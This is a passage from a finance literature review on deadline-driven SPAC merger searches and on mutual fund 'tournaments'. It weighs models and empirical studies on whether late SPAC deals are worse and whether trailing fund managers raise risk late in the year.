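They also simulated 1,000 searches under the contract. The time limit was 272 periods, and 36% of the searches ended in a deal, after 174 periods on average. When they raised the cost of searching from 1.1 to 1.3 per period, the time limit fell to 119 periods, the success rate fell to 29%, and the average value of the chosen targets fell from 3.71 to 3.04.

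Leal and colleagues take this model as evidence that agency costs are built into any search with a deadline. But its main version cannot explain a SPAC merger that leaves shareholders with less than their money in the trust. Every target in that version has a positive value for the investor, so a late deal is worse than the one she would ideally have waited for, but still better than no deal. Feng and colleagues note that if some targets had negative value, the investor might refuse the worst ones even at the end.

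The investor also chooses the falling threshold herself, because it is her least bad option given what she cannot see. A good contract may therefore include some lowering of standards.

### When investors expect bad deals

Investors can also respond by taking their money back. In *A Dynamic Delegated Investment Model of SPACs*, Luo and Sun (2022) study a sponsor and an investor who each anticipate the other's actions. The sponsor finds good and bad deals at random times and can always tell them apart. The investor sometimes learns whether a proposed deal is good or bad, and otherwise learns nothing about it. If she redeems, the deal fails, the SPAC ends and the sponsor gets nothing, so the sponsor can make only one proposal.

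The search has two stages. At first the sponsor proposes only good deals, because it can propose only one deal and still has time to find a good one. The investor knows this, so she accepts a deal even when she cannot tell whether it is good. Later, waiting becomes less valuable, and the sponsor proposes every good deal it finds and some bad ones. The investor then starts to redeem when she cannot tell whether the deal is good.

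Luo and Sun illustrate one result with a SPAC that lasts 24 months and finds a deal every five months on average. One deal in ten is good and triples the money invested, while the rest halve it. The sponsor gets a fifth of the resulting value and the investor gets the remainder. Their formulas imply that the sponsor proposes 26% of the bad deals it finds in the second stage. Good deals then make up 30% of proposals, just enough for an uninformed investor to break even.

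That 26% does not rise as the deadline gets closer, because the investor redeems more often to offset the sponsor's growing temptation. If she can judge half of all deals, the second stage begins six months before the deadline. When she cannot judge a deal, she redeems 58% of the time with three months left and 87% with one month left.

Redemption protects the investor from bad deals and discourages the sponsor from proposing them. But an investor who redeems without knowing a deal's quality will also reject some good ones. The sponsor expects heavy redemption later, even on good deals, so waiting becomes less attractive and a bad deal becomes tempting earlier in the search.

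If the investor rarely recognises a deal's quality, this second effect can be larger than the first. The table compares the investor's average profit per dollar with and without the right to redeem, using the same example:

| Share of deals the investor recognises | Second stage begins | Profit with redemption | Profit without redemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months before the deadline | 47 cents | 25 cents |
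| 10% | 21 months before the deadline | 10 cents | 25 cents |

An investor who can judge the quality of only one deal in ten would be better off without the right to redeem. The sponsor would then hold out for a good deal until the last five and a half months, when it would propose any deal it found, good or bad.

Luo and Sun show that removing the redemption right only near the deadline works better still. If the investor in the second row could redeem at any time except the last 4.6 months, her average profit would rise to 29 cents, and the sponsor would also gain. Because the sponsor can still complete some deal at the end, waiting is more valuable to it in all the earlier months. The investor gives up relatively little, since she would have turned down most good deals in those final months anyway.

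This argument favors weakening a protection when shareholders seem to need it most, and it works only under certain conditions. In the example, a deal made during the ban returns 60 cents on the dollar on average, so the investor would want her right to redeem back as soon as the ban began, and the SPAC would have to commit to the ban from the start. Luo and Sun mention that stock exchange rules already require SPACs to offer redemption to shareholders who vote against a merger, which would conflict with the ban. For an investor who can judge deals well, losing the right altogether would do more harm than good.

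The main version of the model also assumes that redemption prevents the merger, whereas many SPACs have completed mergers after most of their shareholders redeemed. Luo and Sun report that their main conclusions still hold if the sponsor can close the deal after redemption for a smaller reward, and also if the sponsor can sometimes keep a deal in reserve and propose it later.

In another version, the investor can reject a deal without ending the SPAC. This leaves the sponsor worse off, even though it can try again. Because it loses nothing when a proposal fails, it proposes every bad deal in the second stage, and the investor accepts only deals she knows to be good. Leal and colleagues' sponsor can also try again, but it loses something each time a proposal fails, which gives it a reason to hold back the worst proposals.

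Luo and Sun also let the sponsor choose how hard to search. Its effort first rises as the deadline approaches, because the sponsor has less to lose by finding a deal now. Effort then falls just before the deadline, when the investor is so likely to redeem that finding another deal is hardly worth the work.

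## Fund data: do trailing managers take more risk?

Models of fund contests make conflicting predictions about what a trailing manager will do late in the year. Researchers have tested these predictions since the mid-1990s, mostly on US equity funds, and have reached opposite conclusions, often because they measured risk differently.

### The original test

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented US funds with monthly returns from 1976 to 1991. Brown and Starks gave a shorter account of the work in strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*. There they describe how they treated each year from 1980 to 1991 as a separate tournament and ranked the funds by their return from January to July. Funds below the median were trailing and funds above it were leading. For each fund they then compared volatility after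 the ranking date with volatility before it:

risk ratio = σ(August to December) / σ(January to July)

A fund whose volatility rose from 12% to 15% has a ratio of 1.25. Brown and colleagues also split the funds at the median ratio, giving a table with four cells. If rank had nothing to do with later risk, each cell would hold about 25% of the funds. If trailing managers take more risk, the cell for trailing funds with high ratios should hold more than 25%.

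Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, give that percentage for the earliest and latest years of the test. Because both splits are at the median, it determines the other three:

| | Trailing, high ratio | Trailing, low ratio | Leading, high ratio | Leading, low ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If rank made no difference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
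| 1980–1982 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| 1989–1991 | 31.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 31.2% |

In 1989–1991, 62% of trailing funds had a high ratio, compared with 38% of leading funds. In 1980–1982, the trailing funds were more cautious, at 45% compared with 55%. Over all twelve years, trailing funds had high ratios more often than chance would explain, but this was due to the last six years. Brown and colleagues attributed the change to the industry's growth and to investors paying more attention to performance. They also found a larger effect among small funds and new funds.

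The table shows how common the pattern was but not how large the effect was, because a fund whose ratio is barely above the median counts as much as one that doubled its volatility.

### Looking at what the funds held

A fund's volatility can rise because the manager bought riskier stocks or because the stocks already in the portfolio became more volatile. Returns alone don't show which happened, so Chevalier and Ellison, in the 1997 version of their paper on incentives, examined the stocks that funds owned. They estimated from past returns how the stocks moved relative to the market and to one another, kept those estimates fixed, and recalculated each fund's tracking error as its holdings changed (described in Cullen, Gasbarro and colleagues, *Mutual Fund Risk*, 2009).

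Chevalier and Ellison studied 449 growth and growth-and-income funds from 1983 to 1993 and got opposite results from two measures of risk. When they estimated risk from monthly returns, funds that had done well in the first part of the year raised it more, as Goriaev and colleagues report, but when they estimated it from holdings, the trailing funds raised it more. The holdings result cannot come from stocks that became more volatile, so it is better evidence than the four-cell table that managers chose to take more risk. Chevalier and Ellison also suggested that some funds far ahead of the market might add risk in the hope of appearing on published lists of top performers.

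### Daily returns

Brown and colleagues estimated each fund's volatility after July from only five monthly returns. If returns are normally distributed, an estimate from five observations is typically wrong by about a third, and one from a hundred daily returns by about 7%. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, used daily returns for 230 US equity funds from 1985 to 1995. When Busse combined the daily returns into monthly ones, trailing funds again seemed to raise their risk relative to the others, but the effect disappeared when risk was measured from the daily returns.

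Random errors put some funds in the wrong cells, which pushes all four percentages towards 25%, so imprecision alone would not have created a false effect. Busse's explanation is autocorrelation, meaning that one day's return is related to the previous day's. If that correlation is 0.1, gains and losses tend to build on each other, and monthly volatility is about 10% higher than daily volatility alone would imply. When autocorrelation changes between the two parts of the year, a fund's monthly volatility changes even if its daily risk stays the same.

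Later work disputes whether daily data are more reliable. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker found that autocorrelation distorts tests on daily data more than tests on monthly data, according to Jans and Otten (2005) in *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*. Still, Busse showed that the original result depends on how often one measures returns, and a large, widespread change in managers' behaviour should have been visible in both daily and monthly data.

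### Funds that move together

Many funds own the same stocks. If technology stocks fall in the spring and become volatile in the autumn, every fund with a lot of them is likely to land in the trailing, high-ratio cell. The usual test treats each of those funds as separate evidence. It uses the statistic

Q = 16N(f − 0.25)²

where N is the number of funds and f is the proportion of all funds that are trailing with a high ratio. If the funds are independent and rank makes no difference, Q exceeds 3.84 only one time in twenty. With 300 funds and f at 28%, Q is 4.3, so the effect looks real. But if the 300 funds move together so closely that they carry no more information than 50 independent ones, Q should be only 0.7.

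Goriaev and colleagues repeated the test on 811 US growth funds from 1976 to 1994. By the usual standard, trailing funds had high ratios unusually often in every year from 1987 to 1991, and unusually rarely in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1993. They then simulated each year 10,000 times, keeping the funds' actual correlations but assuming that managers didn't respond to their rank. Compared with the simulations, only 1991 was unusual at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such year in 19. In a similar check on a regression, the unusual years were 1978 and 1983, and in both the leading funds had raised their risk more than the trailing funds had.

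Managers may still have responded to their rank, because a test that allows for correlation is less likely to find a real effect as well as a false one. But the simulations weaken the evidence from 1987 to 1991, five consecutive years in which the effect appeared and which included most of the period that drove the original result. A few market events that affected many similar funds could have produced that run.

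### Sorting by return also sorts by risk

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, blamed the conflicting findings on a sorting bias. Sorting funds by their return in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by how much risk they took in that half. Unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal later (mean reversion), and this can look like a response to rank.

Take 100 funds that all have a normal volatility of 16%. In the first half of the year, 50 of them happen to run at 20% and the other 50 at 12%. In the second half they all return to 16%, so the first group has a risk ratio of 0.8 and the second a ratio of 1.33. No manager has reacted to the ranking. Now let the market rise strongly in the first half, so that the riskier funds tend to be ahead:

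| | Low risk at first (ratio 1.33) | High risk at first (ratio 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing funds | 35 | 15 |
| Leading funds | 15 | 35 |

Trailing funds with a high ratio make up 35% of the total, more than in Brown and colleagues' strongest years. If the market had fallen, the riskier funds would have tended to trail, and the figure could have been 15%. A researcher would then have concluded that leading managers take more risk than trailing ones.

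After correcting for this bias, Schwarz found that trailing managers do raise their risk in the second half of the year, whatever the market did in the first half. Schwarz therefore rejects the older tests but supports the claim they were meant to examine.

A simpler correction may work nearly as well. *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) shows that including first-half volatility in the regression, so that funds are compared with others that began the year with similar risk, removes most of the bias. According to Goriaev and colleagues, Chevalier and Ellison had already controlled for first-half volatility in their regressions, as had Koski and Pontiff in their study of 798 US equity funds. Yet with risk measured from returns, Koski and Pontiff found that trailing funds raised it more, while Chevalier and Ellison found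 the opposite. Sorting bias is therefore unlikely to fully explain the mixed results.

### Risk relative to the market

As in Basak and Makarov's model, a manager can bet against the market without making the fund more volatile. If a fund has volatility σf, the market has volatility σm and the correlation between them is ρ, then

tracking error² = σf² + σm² − 2ρσfσm

If a fund and its benchmark both have a volatility of 16% and their correlation is 0.98, the fund's tracking error is 3.2%. If the manager then sells some of the largest companies and buys less typical ones, the correlation might fall to 0.90. The fund's volatility could still be 16%, but its tracking error would more than double, to 7.2%.

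Chen and Pennacchi (2009), in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund's Choice of Risk?*, found that managers of poorly performing funds tended to raise tracking error but not total volatility, according to Cullen and colleagues' summary. The result supports the idea behind the 1996 study but counts against its use of total volatility to measure risk.

Cullen and colleagues then tested the idea on managers' trades and did not confirm it. They inferred the trades of 3,142 US funds between 1991 and 2006 from changes in reported holdings. For each fund and period, they divided the stocks into 20 groups of equal value according to how much each stock added to the fund's risk. A manager who bought mainly from the riskiest groups and sold mainly from the safest was probably trying to raise risk. If a manager's trades were spread evenly across the groups, any change in risk was probably a side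 effect of trading for other reasons.

More funds traded to reduce tracking error than to raise it, and past performance did not predict which they would do. Cullen and colleagues found weak evidence that trailing managers deliberately traded to lower total volatility. Risk reverted to the mean in the sample as a whole, but not among the funds that traded to change their risk, which is what we would expect if mean reversion is largely accidental.

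This is a serious challenge to Chen and Pennacchi's result because it examines what managers bought and sold. But Cullen and colleagues measured past performance over rolling periods of three, six and nine months, not just at midyear. If managers gamble only in the autumn, data from the rest of the year would dilute the effect. Most funds also reported their holdings quarterly, so a bet that a manager opened in October and closed before the end of December would not appear in those reports.

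### What happens if the manager does nothing

*Fund performance and subsequent risk* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) examines how a fund's volatility would have changed if its manager had not traded. We would expect some change, since stocks that have fallen tend to become more volatile, partly because of debt. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $50 million, leaving $50 million for shareholders. A 10% fall in the value of the assets costs shareholders 20%. If the assets have already dropped to $80 million, shareholders have only $30 million left, and another 10% fall costs them about 27%.

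Stocks tend to become more volatile after they fall. A trailing fund usually owns more of these stocks, so its volatility should rise relative to a leader's even if neither manager trades. Karoui and Meier confirmed the stock-level pattern in 19,177 US stocks from 1991 to 2010. The change in a stock's volatility was 0.49 percentage points higher for every 10 percentiles lower it ranked by first-half return.

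Among 5,565 actively managed funds, the same difference in rank was associated with only 0.06 percentage points of extra volatility. Leading funds raised their volatility more than trailing funds in 1991–2000, but the reverse was true in 2001–2010.

Karoui and Meier also ran the test on 570 index funds. An index fund copies a published list of stocks, so its manager has almost no freedom to gamble. Trailing index funds still showed larger increases in volatility over the full period, though the statistical evidence was weak. The usual test can therefore produce signs of a "tournament" even when fund managers are not competing in one.

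To isolate managers' decisions, Karoui and Meier calculated how volatile each fund would have been if it had kept its previously reported holdings, and subtracted this from its actual volatility. They called the difference the volatility gap. Changes in the volatility of the holdings alone accounted for 66% of the variation in how much the active funds' volatility changed, and changes in the volatility gap alone accounted for 33%. A fund's rank at midyear did not predict how its volatility gap would change, so trailing managers were not adding more risk through their trades in the second half.

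The original claim could still be partly true, for two reasons. Trades made before the end of June slightly raised the later risk of trailing funds, by about 0.05 percentage points for each tenth of the ranking, so some managers may have begun to respond early. Karoui and Meier also accept that managers may see their portfolios become riskier and decide to leave them alone. A trailing manager who wants more risk doesn't need to trade if the fund's stocks have already become riskier.

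### Evidence that leaders lock in

Chen and colleagues used daily returns to test their lock-in model. Their sample has 58,419 fund-years in 288 separate contests, one for each investment style in each year from 1999 to 2022. Leading funds are the top fifth of a contest at the end of June and trailing funds the bottom fifth. The table gives the average change in annualised volatility from the first half of the year to the second, leaving aside the exceptional rise in 2008:

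| Position at the end of June | Change in volatility | Difference from middle funds |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | −2.40 points | −0.421 |
| Middle | −1.98 points | |
| Trailing | −2.32 points | −0.337 |

All three groups became less volatile. The trailing funds cut their volatility more than the middle funds did, which is the opposite of what Brown and colleagues' explanation predicts. The leaders cut theirs by only 0.08 points more than the trailing funds.

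A gap between leaders and trailing funds can therefore appear without any trailing manager adding risk. Suppose a leader goes from 20% volatility to 16% and a trailing fund goes from 20% to 18%, giving ratios of 0.8 and 0.9. If the median ratio is 0.85, the trailing fund would count as high in the four-cell table even though its manager reduced risk. Brown and Starks noted in their strategy+business article that a leading manager might cut risk to lock in a return.

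To see whether leaders were protecting their position, Chen and colleagues checked whether the cuts grew with the size of the lead and as the year ran out. They repeated the comparison with later and later ranking dates, each time measuring volatility from that date to the end of December against volatility from January to June. The differences from middle funds, in percentage points of annualised volatility, were:

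| Position in the ranking | From July | From October | From December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |
| Next 5% | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| Next 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

In July, the top 5% of funds account for all of the leaders' average cut in risk. By December, the next 5% are cutting risk too, as the lock-in model predicts, and the average cut across all leaders has grown from 0.421 points to 0.821. Over the same months, the trailing funds' cut shrinks until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it does not turn into an increase.

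In a separate regression, each additional point of lead was associated with a further 0.63-point cut in volatility. Chen and colleagues give the example of a fund 10 points above the threshold for the leading group, whose volatility would fall by an extra 6.3 points. Few funds lead by that much in June. The median leader was 1.53 points above the threshold and a fund at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points above it, which implies that their cuts differed by about 1.1 points.

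Mean reversion could explain part of these results. Funds finish the first half at either end of the ranking partly because they took unusual risks, so risk should fall in both groups afterwards whatever their managers intend. That would explain why trailing funds cut risk, which is otherwise puzzling. Chen and colleagues reply that distance from the middle of the ranking matters much more for leaders than for trailing funds, and that mean reversion does not obviously explain this difference.

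Karoui and Meier's work suggests that the pattern could appear even without any trades. If stocks that have risen tend to become less volatile and stocks that have fallen tend to become more volatile, the leaders' cut in risk would look larger and the trailing funds' cut smaller. The pattern remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted returns for market movements and three common investment styles. But they used returns, not holdings, so they could not check whether the leaders had actually sold their riskier stocks.

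The paper by Chen and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis* in September 2025, is the most recent large test of the claim. Repeating the test with holdings data would be useful because it could show whether leading managers lock in their lead through trades or mainly benefit from less volatile stocks.

### What changes in risk cost investors

Large changes in risk are common. Huang and colleagues examined 2,335 US equity funds between 1980 and 2006, and in a typical quarter 27% of them changed their annualised volatility by more than 2.5 percentage points. They measured the change by calculating how volatile a fund's current holdings would have been over the previous 36 months and subtracting the fund's actual volatility over the same period. Because both figures cover the same months, a general rise in market volatility does not count as a decision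 to take more risk.

The funds that raised their risk the most later earned 2.6% a year less than a standard model of stock returns predicted, while funds with steady risk earned 0.7% a year less than predicted. The difference is about $190 a year on a $10,000 investment.

Huang and colleagues also compared funds that had more to gain from new money with funds that had less. Among funds with above-median fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and those funds fell short of the model by 2.9% a year. Among lower-fee funds, 10.5% did so, and they fell short by 1.2%. Younger and smaller funds were also more likely to shift risk, and fell short by more when they did.

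The losses came mainly from bets on particular companies or industries. Funds that raised risk by holding less cash, or by buying stocks that swing more with the market, lost much less. The lock-in model also predicts that trailing managers will bet on particular companies and industries. Trading costs are unlikely to explain the losses, which were concentrated in funds that traded little.

The 1.9-point difference still doesn't measure what tournaments cost investors, because Huang and colleagues sorted funds by how much they changed their risk, not by whether they were trailing at midyear. They also acknowledge that weak managers may be more inclined to change risk, perhaps because they wrongly believe they can time the market or lack the confidence to stick to a strategy. Such managers might have done badly even if they had kept their risk steady.

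### Other fund markets

Jans and Otten applied Brown and colleagues' method to 422 UK equity funds from 1989 to 2003. They tried five ranking dates, from the end of April to the end of August. Over the whole period, only the May date gave a significant result, and in that case the leading funds had raised their risk more than the trailing funds. The July date, which had given the clearest result in the US study, gave no significant result. Leaving out the funds that had closed made little difference.

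Between 1989 and 1996, four of the five dates supported the claim that trailing funds raise risk more, but between 1997 and 2003, four of the five supported the reverse. Jans and Otten suggest that the 1996 paper itself caused the reversal, because leading managers learned from it that trailing rivals would gamble and took more risk to stay ahead, as in Taylor's model.

The timing fits, but other explanations seem at least as likely. The later period includes the boom and collapse in technology stocks, when many funds made similar gains and losses at the same time. Jans and Otten included funds with different investment styles to reduce this problem, but they still used the four-cell table. According to Schwarz, the market's direction alone could reverse the result in such a table.

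In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Melton, Zorn and DeFusco studied funds through which US investors buy foreign stocks, using returns from 1989 to 1997. Results for global funds, which can also hold US stocks, supported the claim only when the ranking date was the end of April. Results for international funds, which hold no US stocks, supported it only when the date was the end of August. Among international funds that aimed for growth, the significant results contradicted the claim. With so many combinations of dates and groups, a few positive results would be expected by chance. Melton and colleagues suggest that people buy these funds to diversify and pay less attention to rank, which would weaken trailing managers' incentive to take more risk.

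### What remains of the claim

Trailing managers as a group probably haven't made their funds more volatile late in the year in recent decades. Chen and colleagues' sample is the largest and has the most precise measure of volatility, and the trailing funds in it became less volatile. The problems with their test make it harder to conclude that leading managers were deliberately cautious, but they aren't evidence that trailing funds actually became more volatile.

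The 1980s are harder to judge. Brown and colleagues' result for the end of the decade could come from correlated funds and sorting bias, but neither problem easily explains why Chevalier and Ellison found a similar response in holdings. Managers may really have gambled more then, when the reward for reaching the top of the ranking appears to have been larger.

It is more plausible that some trailing managers make larger bets relative to the market, without necessarily making their funds more volatile. Chen and Pennacchi's findings support this narrower claim, but Cullen and colleagues' findings count against it, so it remains unsettled. The average effect could also be near zero because some trailing managers gamble while others, afraid of losing their jobs, become more cautious. To test this, researchers have to compare managers with different contracts and job security.

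## Merger data: are late SPAC deals worse?

If sponsors lower their standards as the deadline approaches, mergers announced late in the search should turn out worse than earlier ones. Three studies, together covering SPACs from 2003 to 2024, all found that late deals did worse. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, and a late deal can be poor for reasons other than the sponsor's pay.

### Deals near the two-year limit

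Dimitrova studied 73 mergers that SPACs completed between 2004 and 2010. These SPACs normally had 18 months to announce a deal and another six to complete it. By the dates she lists, 25 of the 73 mergers closed within a week of the second anniversary of the SPAC's prospectus. One of them, Triplecrown Acquisition Corp., merged with Cullen Agricultural Technologies on 22 October 2009, exactly two years after its prospectus date.

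Investors who kept their shares generally did badly. In the year after the merger the average share lost 41%, while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, lost 1.3%. To see whether timing mattered, Dimitrova calculated each SPAC's return over the four years from its IPO and subtracted the average return of other companies that listed in the same year. She then fitted a curve:

adjusted return = aL − bL² + other factors

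where L is the natural logarithm of the number of days between the IPO and the merger announcement. The squared term allows returns to rise with a longer search and then fall. In one version a is 3.667 and b is 0.316, which puts the peak at L = a/2b = 5.80, or about 330 days. In all seven versions the best time to announce was between 10 and 13 months after the IPO, and both very early and very late deals did worse.

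Dimitrova reports that a deal announced at the end of the two years returned 8.8% less than one announced at the best time. Her published coefficients imply a larger gap at that point, day 730, of between 11 and 23 percentage points depending on the version. A gap of 8.8 points would fit an announcement around month 20. That timing may be more realistic, since a sponsor who announced on the last day would have no time to hold a vote.

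The same coefficients imply that very early deals did even worse, with a deal announced after three months about 51 points below the best. Part of this may come from measuring every return over four years from the IPO, which makes late deals look better relative to early ones. A SPAC that merges early spends most of those years as an operating company, and these companies tended to keep losing value. One that merges at the deadline spends half of them holding cash in trust.

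Returns over the three days around the announcement don't have this problem, and they follow a similar curve, peaking for deals announced around six or seven months after the IPO. Based on the coefficients, the return for a deal announced at the two-year limit would be roughly six to eight percentage points below that peak.

### What 73 mergers can show

Only 67 of the mergers had enough data for the regressions, which included about 20 explanatory variables. Four-year returns had a standard deviation of 55 points, so a difference of 8.8 points is small compared with the variation between SPACs. Dimitrova gives no margin of error for that difference. The shape of the curve adds uncertainty because it falls on both sides of its peak, so bad results among very early deals can lower the estimate for very late ones.

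In about two-thirds of the SPACs in her sample, the underwriter had agreed to wait for part of its fee until a merger closed. She estimates that four-year returns were 47.9 points lower in those SPACs, more than five times the reported deadline effect. The data are too thin to conclude that the underwriter's incentive does more damage than the sponsor's deadline. In one typical version, the estimate is 49.9 points with a standard error of about 19, so the 95% range runs from roughly 13 to 87.

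In six of the seven versions, the fee estimate also applies only when the underwriter did not advise on the merger. When it did, the coefficients imply that SPACs with deferred fees returned 11 to 31 points more than those without. If deferred fees lead underwriters to push bad deals, one would expect the opposite, because an adviser has more chance to push them. But only four of the 73 mergers had an underwriter that advised without a deferred fee, so a few unusual companies could have produced the result. Deferred fees also became more common over the period, so the estimate may partly reflect when a SPAC listed.

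### Announcement returns before and during the boom

Kiesel, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2022), in *SPAC merger announcement returns and subsequent performance*, examined 236 completed mergers announced between January 2012 and June 2021. Over the five trading days starting the day before the announcement, the SPAC's shares beat the Russell 2000 by 7.4% on average. The gain was smaller for SPACs that had searched for longer than the median of 278 trading days, or about 13 months:

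| Length of search | Mergers | Average gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278 trading days or fewer | 117 | 10.0% | 2.9% |
| More than 278 trading days | 119 | 4.8% | 1.4% |

The averages differ by 5.2 points but the medians by only 1.5, so much of the gap comes from a minority of deals whose shares jumped. Many of those jumps came during the SPAC boom. The average gain was 2.1% for deals announced before 2020 and 11.8% for those announced from January 2020 to June 2021.

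The table does not adjust for this. If boom deals also had shorter searches, the quick group would look better even if speed made no difference. For the boom to explain the whole gap, boom deals would have to make up about 82% of the quick group and 28% of the slow one. Kiesel and colleagues don't report the actual shares. An imbalance that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

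The comparison also provides little evidence about the deadline itself. A SPAC with a two-year limit that announces in its fourteenth month is counted as slow, even though it has ten months left. Kiesel and colleagues' result agrees with Dimitrova's for most of the slow group, because her curve for announcement returns turns down after six or seven months. They describe their result as a reversal of hers because they read her as finding that longer searches bring better announcement returns.

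SPACs with shorter searches also had better later returns. Across 109 mergers, they were 8.6 points behind the Russell 2000 eighteen months after the announcement, while SPACs with longer searches were 32.0 points behind. The link between long searches and low returns remained after Kiesel and colleagues adjusted for year, industry, the target's relative size and whether a leading bank was involved.

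Over 24 months, the quicker group beat the index by 5.1 points and the slower group trailed it by 41.7 points, but after the same adjustments the link was no longer statistically significant. Only 93 mergers had returns for that long, and one of them beat the index by 1,352 points, which raised its group's average by about 30 points.

### A merger rate that rises with time

Leal and colleagues assembled a much larger sample of 1,231 SPACs that listed between November 2009 and August 2024. By the end of that period, 625 had completed a merger, 402 had liquidated, 101 had announced a deal and 103 were still searching. A study of completed mergers alone would miss the SPACs that searched for a long time and found nothing, so Leal and colleagues included them and used how long each had gone without merging in their analysis.

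They measured time as a fraction of each SPAC's maximum life, including every extension it was allowed, and scaled that life to 365 units. The search ends when the SPAC announces its target. They then estimated the merger rate, meaning how likely a SPAC that is still searching is to find a partner in the next short interval, with a Weibull curve:

h(d) = pγ(γd)^(p−1)

Here d is the time used so far, γ depends on the characteristics of the SPAC, and p determines how the merger rate changes over time. The rate is constant if p is 1, rises in a straight line if p is 2, and rises faster and faster if p is above 2. Leal and colleagues estimated p at 2.113. A SPAC that has used 90% of its time is therefore about 2.2 times as likely to merge in the next short interval as a similar one that has used 45%.

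They describe the rate as rising faster as the deadline approaches. The evidence that it rises is strong, but the evidence that the rise accelerates is weaker. With a standard error of 0.066, the 95% range for p runs from 1.98 to 2.24, which just includes 2, the value at which the rate would rise in a straight line.

Some of the rise is also unrelated to the deadline. A new SPAC needs months to find and negotiate with a company, so its merger rate starts close to zero. A Weibull curve has only one shape parameter, and a slow start can increase that parameter even if nobody rushes at the end. However, Leal and colleagues tried five other curves, including some that allow the rate to fall late in a SPAC's life, and judged the Weibull the best fit.

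### Which mergers count as late

The obvious way to identify late mergers is to count the days left. Leal and colleagues instead calculated each SPAC's estimated merger rate at the time of its deal and classed the highest tenth as late. They prefer this measure because it takes account of the market and the SPAC's own circumstances as well as the calendar. These are the largest influences on the estimated rate, apart from time, the year and the industry:

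| Characteristic | Estimated merger rate multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The target is in the United States | 4.21 |
| All shareholders redeem, compared with none | 2.20 |
| Each SPAC the sponsor has launched before | 1.11 |
| Each extra point on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility | 0.90 |
| An earlier deal fell through | 0.27 |

A SPAC can have a high merger rate without being close to its deadline. The estimated rate is 4.21 times as high for a US target as for a foreign one, and time alone would raise it that much only if the SPAC had used about 3.6 times as much of its life. A SPAC that announces a US target just over a quarter of the way through its life therefore has the same estimated rate as an otherwise identical one that announces a foreign target on its last day.

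The figure for US targets also looks artificial. About 508 of the 1,231 SPACs are counted as having a US target, almost exactly the number expected among the 625 completed mergers alone. The variable therefore seems to mark SPACs that had already completed a deal, which would make it appear to predict mergers very well. When Leal and colleagues estimated merger rates for completed mergers only, having a US target made no clear difference.

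Redemptions raise a different problem. Shareholders redeem after the announcement and are more likely to do so when they dislike the deal, so the measure of lateness partly reflects how investors received the merger. Leal and colleagues adjust for redemptions and target location when they compare returns, which should remove much of the distortion. Their tables don't include a version that measures lateness using only the days left, which would have been a useful check.

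### How much lower the returns are

Across the mergers with share-price data, the average announcement return was about 5%. Leal and colleagues compared the latest tenth of deals, around 40, with the rest. They adjusted for the year, the target's industry, the stock market's return, redemptions and several features of the SPAC's board and ownership. Announcement returns for late deals were 4.0 percentage points lower over three days, 5.4 lower over seven and 8.1 lower over 21.

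The paper gives two other ranges as well, and they don't all describe the same comparison:

| Range in the paper | What the paper says it describes | What the results tables show |
|---|---|---|
| 4–8% | All late mergers compared with the rest | 4.0, 5.4 and 8.1 points, depending on the number of days |
| 8–11% | All late mergers, in a summary of the results | No single comparison gives this range |
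| 9–11% | Late mergers without certain protective contract clauses | 10.9 points over three days and 12.6 over seven |

The 9–11% range matches a different result, in which one combination of three clauses raised the returns of late mergers by 9.5 to 11.0 percentage points. The range for late mergers in general is 4–8%.

The gap of 4 points is smaller than the average gain of 5, which suggests that even late announcements usually raised the share price a little. But as Dimitrova points out, a price can also rise because a deal is less bad than the market had feared, so a gain doesn't mean that investors thought the deal was good.

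### Harder work near the end

The rising merger rate could reflect extra effort near the deadline instead of lower standards, but the returns help distinguish the two. A sponsor who works harder sees more companies and can be choosier, so effort alone should not make late deals worse.

Effort could still play a part if hurried sponsors check targets less carefully. A sponsor might then believe that a late target was as good as the ones it had turned down. None of the three studies measures how thoroughly sponsors investigated their targets, so they don't show whether sponsors chose bad targets carelessly or knowingly.

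### Weaker sponsors and scarcer targets

Late deals could be worse even if no sponsor changes its standards, because weak sponsors may both take longer and choose worse companies. Kiesel and colleagues found some evidence that the quality of the people involved matters. Over 18 months, mergers with a leading bank beat the index by 3.2 percentage points, while the others trailed it by 30.3. Longer searches were still associated with lower returns after the study adjusted for the bank's reputation, so reputation does not explain the whole difference.

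In Leal and colleagues' study, sponsors who had launched SPACs before had higher estimated merger rates, which makes their deals more likely to count as late. This makes it hard to attribute late deals' results to inexperience. However, the comparison of returns does not adjust for the sponsor's record, and having launched several SPACs does not prove skill.

A better test would compare each sponsor's late deals with its own early ones across several SPACs. None of the three studies does this. There may be enough data to try it, since about 30% of the SPACs in Leal and colleagues' sample came from groups that had launched between one and four before.

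The best targets may also be gone by the time a late sponsor chooses. Comparing deals from the same year removes some of this effect, because a general shortage of good companies would affect every SPAC then looking for one. But it does not account for an individual sponsor running out of candidates. Sponsors typically search an industry or region they know, and after 20 months they may have few companies left there to approach. Testing this would require records of the targets that sponsors turned down, which outsiders rarely see.

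### Falling markets

Late deals may do worse simply because they are announced in worse markets. All three studies subtract the return of a market index or of other new listings, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain their results. But the SPAC market can cool on its own, as it did after the boom. Leal and colleagues, in their main results, and Kiesel and colleagues, in their 18-month results, allow for this by comparing deals from the same year.

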